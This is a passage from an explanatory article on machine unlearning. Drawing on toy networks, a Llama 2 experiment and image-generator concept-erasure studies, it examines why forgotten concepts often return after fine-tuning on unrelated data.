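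Neurons like these are called *positive neurons*, because their outgoing weights push the answer towards "true". Sharing them between clauses causes errors. For example, x₃ and x₄ belong to different clauses but have two positive neurons in common, so together they produce some false evidence. *Negative neurons* correct these errors by pushing towards "false". One of them has positive weights from both x₃ and x₄, so it responds when both are true. Its weights from x₃ and x₁₁, which form a real clause, have opposite signs and largely cancel, so it interferes much less when that clause is satisfied.

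Kodama and colleagues used three methods other than pruning to make their networks forget clauses. *Gradient ascent* trains the network to do worse on the target. The *task vector* method trains a copy to do better on the target, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. *Distillation* trains a new network from random weights to imitate the old one on examples without the target.

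They then fine-tuned each network on the other clauses only, for up to 60 epochs (passes through the data). A clause counted as recovered when the network recognised 80 per cent of the inputs that satisfied it. In the table, a weight change of 0 means that the positive neurons kept the same pattern of weights for the target, and 1 means that the new pattern is unrelated:

| Method | Weight change | Recovered, no variables shared between clauses | Recovered, some variables shared |
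|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 46% (median 37 epochs) | 83% (25 epochs) |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 83% (14 epochs) | 100% (6 epochs) |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 0% | 6% (59 epochs) |

Gradient ascent and task vectors stopped the networks from recognising the clause but left its weight pattern almost untouched. Distillation produced a new pattern, and the clause hardly ever came back, even when the fine-tuning data included it with other clauses. It returned reliably only when the researchers trained on that clause alone. An essay about similar work on language models, *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, also attributes relearning to the structure behind a capability staying in the weights, where a little training is enough to reconnect it.

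### Does shared structure pull the clause back?

Kodama and colleagues considered two explanations for why the target recovers after training on unrelated clauses. The erasure might be so shallow that any small random change undoes it. Or the target might share structure with the other clauses, so that training on them restores it.

To decide between these, they looked at the weights that connect each clause's variables to each neuron. Let d₀ be the change that would take these weights from the erased network back to the original, and d_f the change that fine-tuning made. They calculated

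parallel fraction = |part of d_f parallel to d₀| / |d_f|

After task vector erasure and training on unrelated clauses, the average was between 0.96 and 1.00. Random changes would give an average of about 0.42 for clauses of four variables and 0.29 for clauses of eight, so random drift is a poor explanation.

But a high parallel fraction doesn't establish that sharing is the cause. All the variables in a clause play the same role, so erasure may lower their weights by similar amounts, and later training may raise them by similar amounts. The two changes would then be parallel regardless of which neurons the clauses shared. Recovery is also measured only on inputs that satisfy the target, so a network that had become more likely to output "true" for every input would appear to have recovered. The distilled networks showed no such general drift, so this is less likely to explain all of the recovery.

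The table offers better evidence. Targets that shared variables with other clauses came back more often and sooner, as the explanation predicts. But the weights moved about equally far in both cases, and many targets that shared no variables also recovered, though they may still have shared neurons. The weights show which neurons each clause uses, so researchers could check whether the targets that shared the most neurons came back fastest.

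### When repair brings the concept back

A test on a language model supports the idea more strongly. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, made a Llama 2 model forget ten of 200 fictitious authors. They then fine-tuned it either on other facts about the same ten, such as their birthplaces, or on the full names of different authors, using the same form of question. Fine-tuning on the different authors' names brought back more of the forgotten names, even though the facts about the ten included those names. A name counted as recovered only if it was exactly right, so the model is unlikely to have guessed it.

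The unlearning seems to have suppressed the stock phrase that introduces a name more than the name itself. Other authors' answers use the same phrase, so training on those answers restored it, and the forgotten names reappeared. When Yoon and colleagues first reworded the forget set in many ways, unlearning suppressed the names directly. With enough unlearning, the names stayed forgotten in the same test, and the model also did better on the authors it was supposed to keep.

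*BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, found that models relearned forgotten material more strongly when the new data overlapped more with it. Yoon and colleagues later found that data on a related topic lost most of this advantage when models were trained for the same amount on each dataset.

Pruning could have the same weakness. If a generator stops drawing golf balls because pruning damaged something that also helps draw eggs and street lamps, training that restores its ability to draw eggs and lamps may also bring back the golf balls. Deng and colleagues suggest combining pruning with fine-tuning for long lists of targets, and that combination would need to be tested for this weakness.

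Shared layers can preserve traces of earlier learning even after long training on something else. *Lost but not erased* (2026) describes speech models that were trained on German and then only on French. They later relearned German in 13 to 14 per cent fewer steps than models learning it for the first time. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the earliest layers.

### Image generators after ordinary fine-tuning

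George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Unlearning* that erased concepts return in image generators after fine-tuning, even on general or unrelated prompts. In a test where golf balls were the erased concept, they fine-tuned on ten other concepts, from golf clubs to piano keyboards, and screened out any pictures that contained golf balls. The share of generated pictures with recognisable golf balls rose from 0 to 46 per cent when the concept had been erased with SalUn, but only from 0 to 4 per cent with another method, Receler.

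Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, found a similar range. They erased 100 celebrities or three kinds of object, then fine-tuned on other celebrities or objects. The figures show how often the generator still produced the erased concepts:

| Method | Celebrities: before, after | Objects: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14%, 95% | 19%, 99% |
| SalUn | 36%, 94% | 83%, 91% |
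| SHS | 8%, 89% | 40%, 100% |
| MACE | 4%, 39% | 5%, 3% |
| UCE | 0.1%, 0.4% | 2%, 3% |

The concept returned even though SalUn and SHS both begin by selecting the weights that matter most for it. UCE, which redirects the concept's name to something more general, was the most resistant here. It did less well in George and colleagues' tests, where the figure for golf balls rose from 1 to 11 per cent.

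Neither study compared the results with a generator that had never seen the erased concepts. Such a generator might also learn something about golf balls from pictures of golf clubs. That comparison is possible with small image classifiers. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on forgotten examples could rise from about 50 to nearly 100 per cent after fine-tuning on the retain set alone. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) notes that models retrained without those examples did not show this recovery, so the unlearned classifiers must have kept some information about them. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* reports that many unlearning methods work mainly by breaking the match between a network's last-layer features and its classifier.

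Suriyakumar and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that overlap with the new training data causes the return. They use a linear model W that predicts the noise ε in a noisy picture x = √α·x₀ + √(1−α)·ε, where x₀ is the original picture. The gradient of its squared error is

2(WΣ − √(1−α)·I)

where Σ is the average of xxᵀ. Let P be the projection onto the erased concept's directions. If erasure was complete, then PW = 0, and the gradient within those directions is

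−2√(1−α)·P

This expression doesn't depend on the pictures. In this model, any fine-tuning pushes the weights back into the erased directions, even if the new pictures have nothing in common with the concept. The model therefore can't be used to show that overlap between the pictures and the concept causes the concept to come back.

None of the methods in these image tests is pruning, and the result for pruning may depend on whether engineers delete whole neurons or single connections. A hidden neuron whose weights and bias are all zero also has zero activation under a function such as ReLU. The gradients of its outgoing weights are proportional to that activation, and those of its incoming weights and bias are proportional to the outgoing weights. All of these gradients are therefore zero, so ordinary training can't revive the neuron, and the concept could return only through other neurons.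 ConceptPrune and Forget-It-All delete single connections, which leaves most neurons active. Further training can change the deleted weights again unless engineers hold them at zero.
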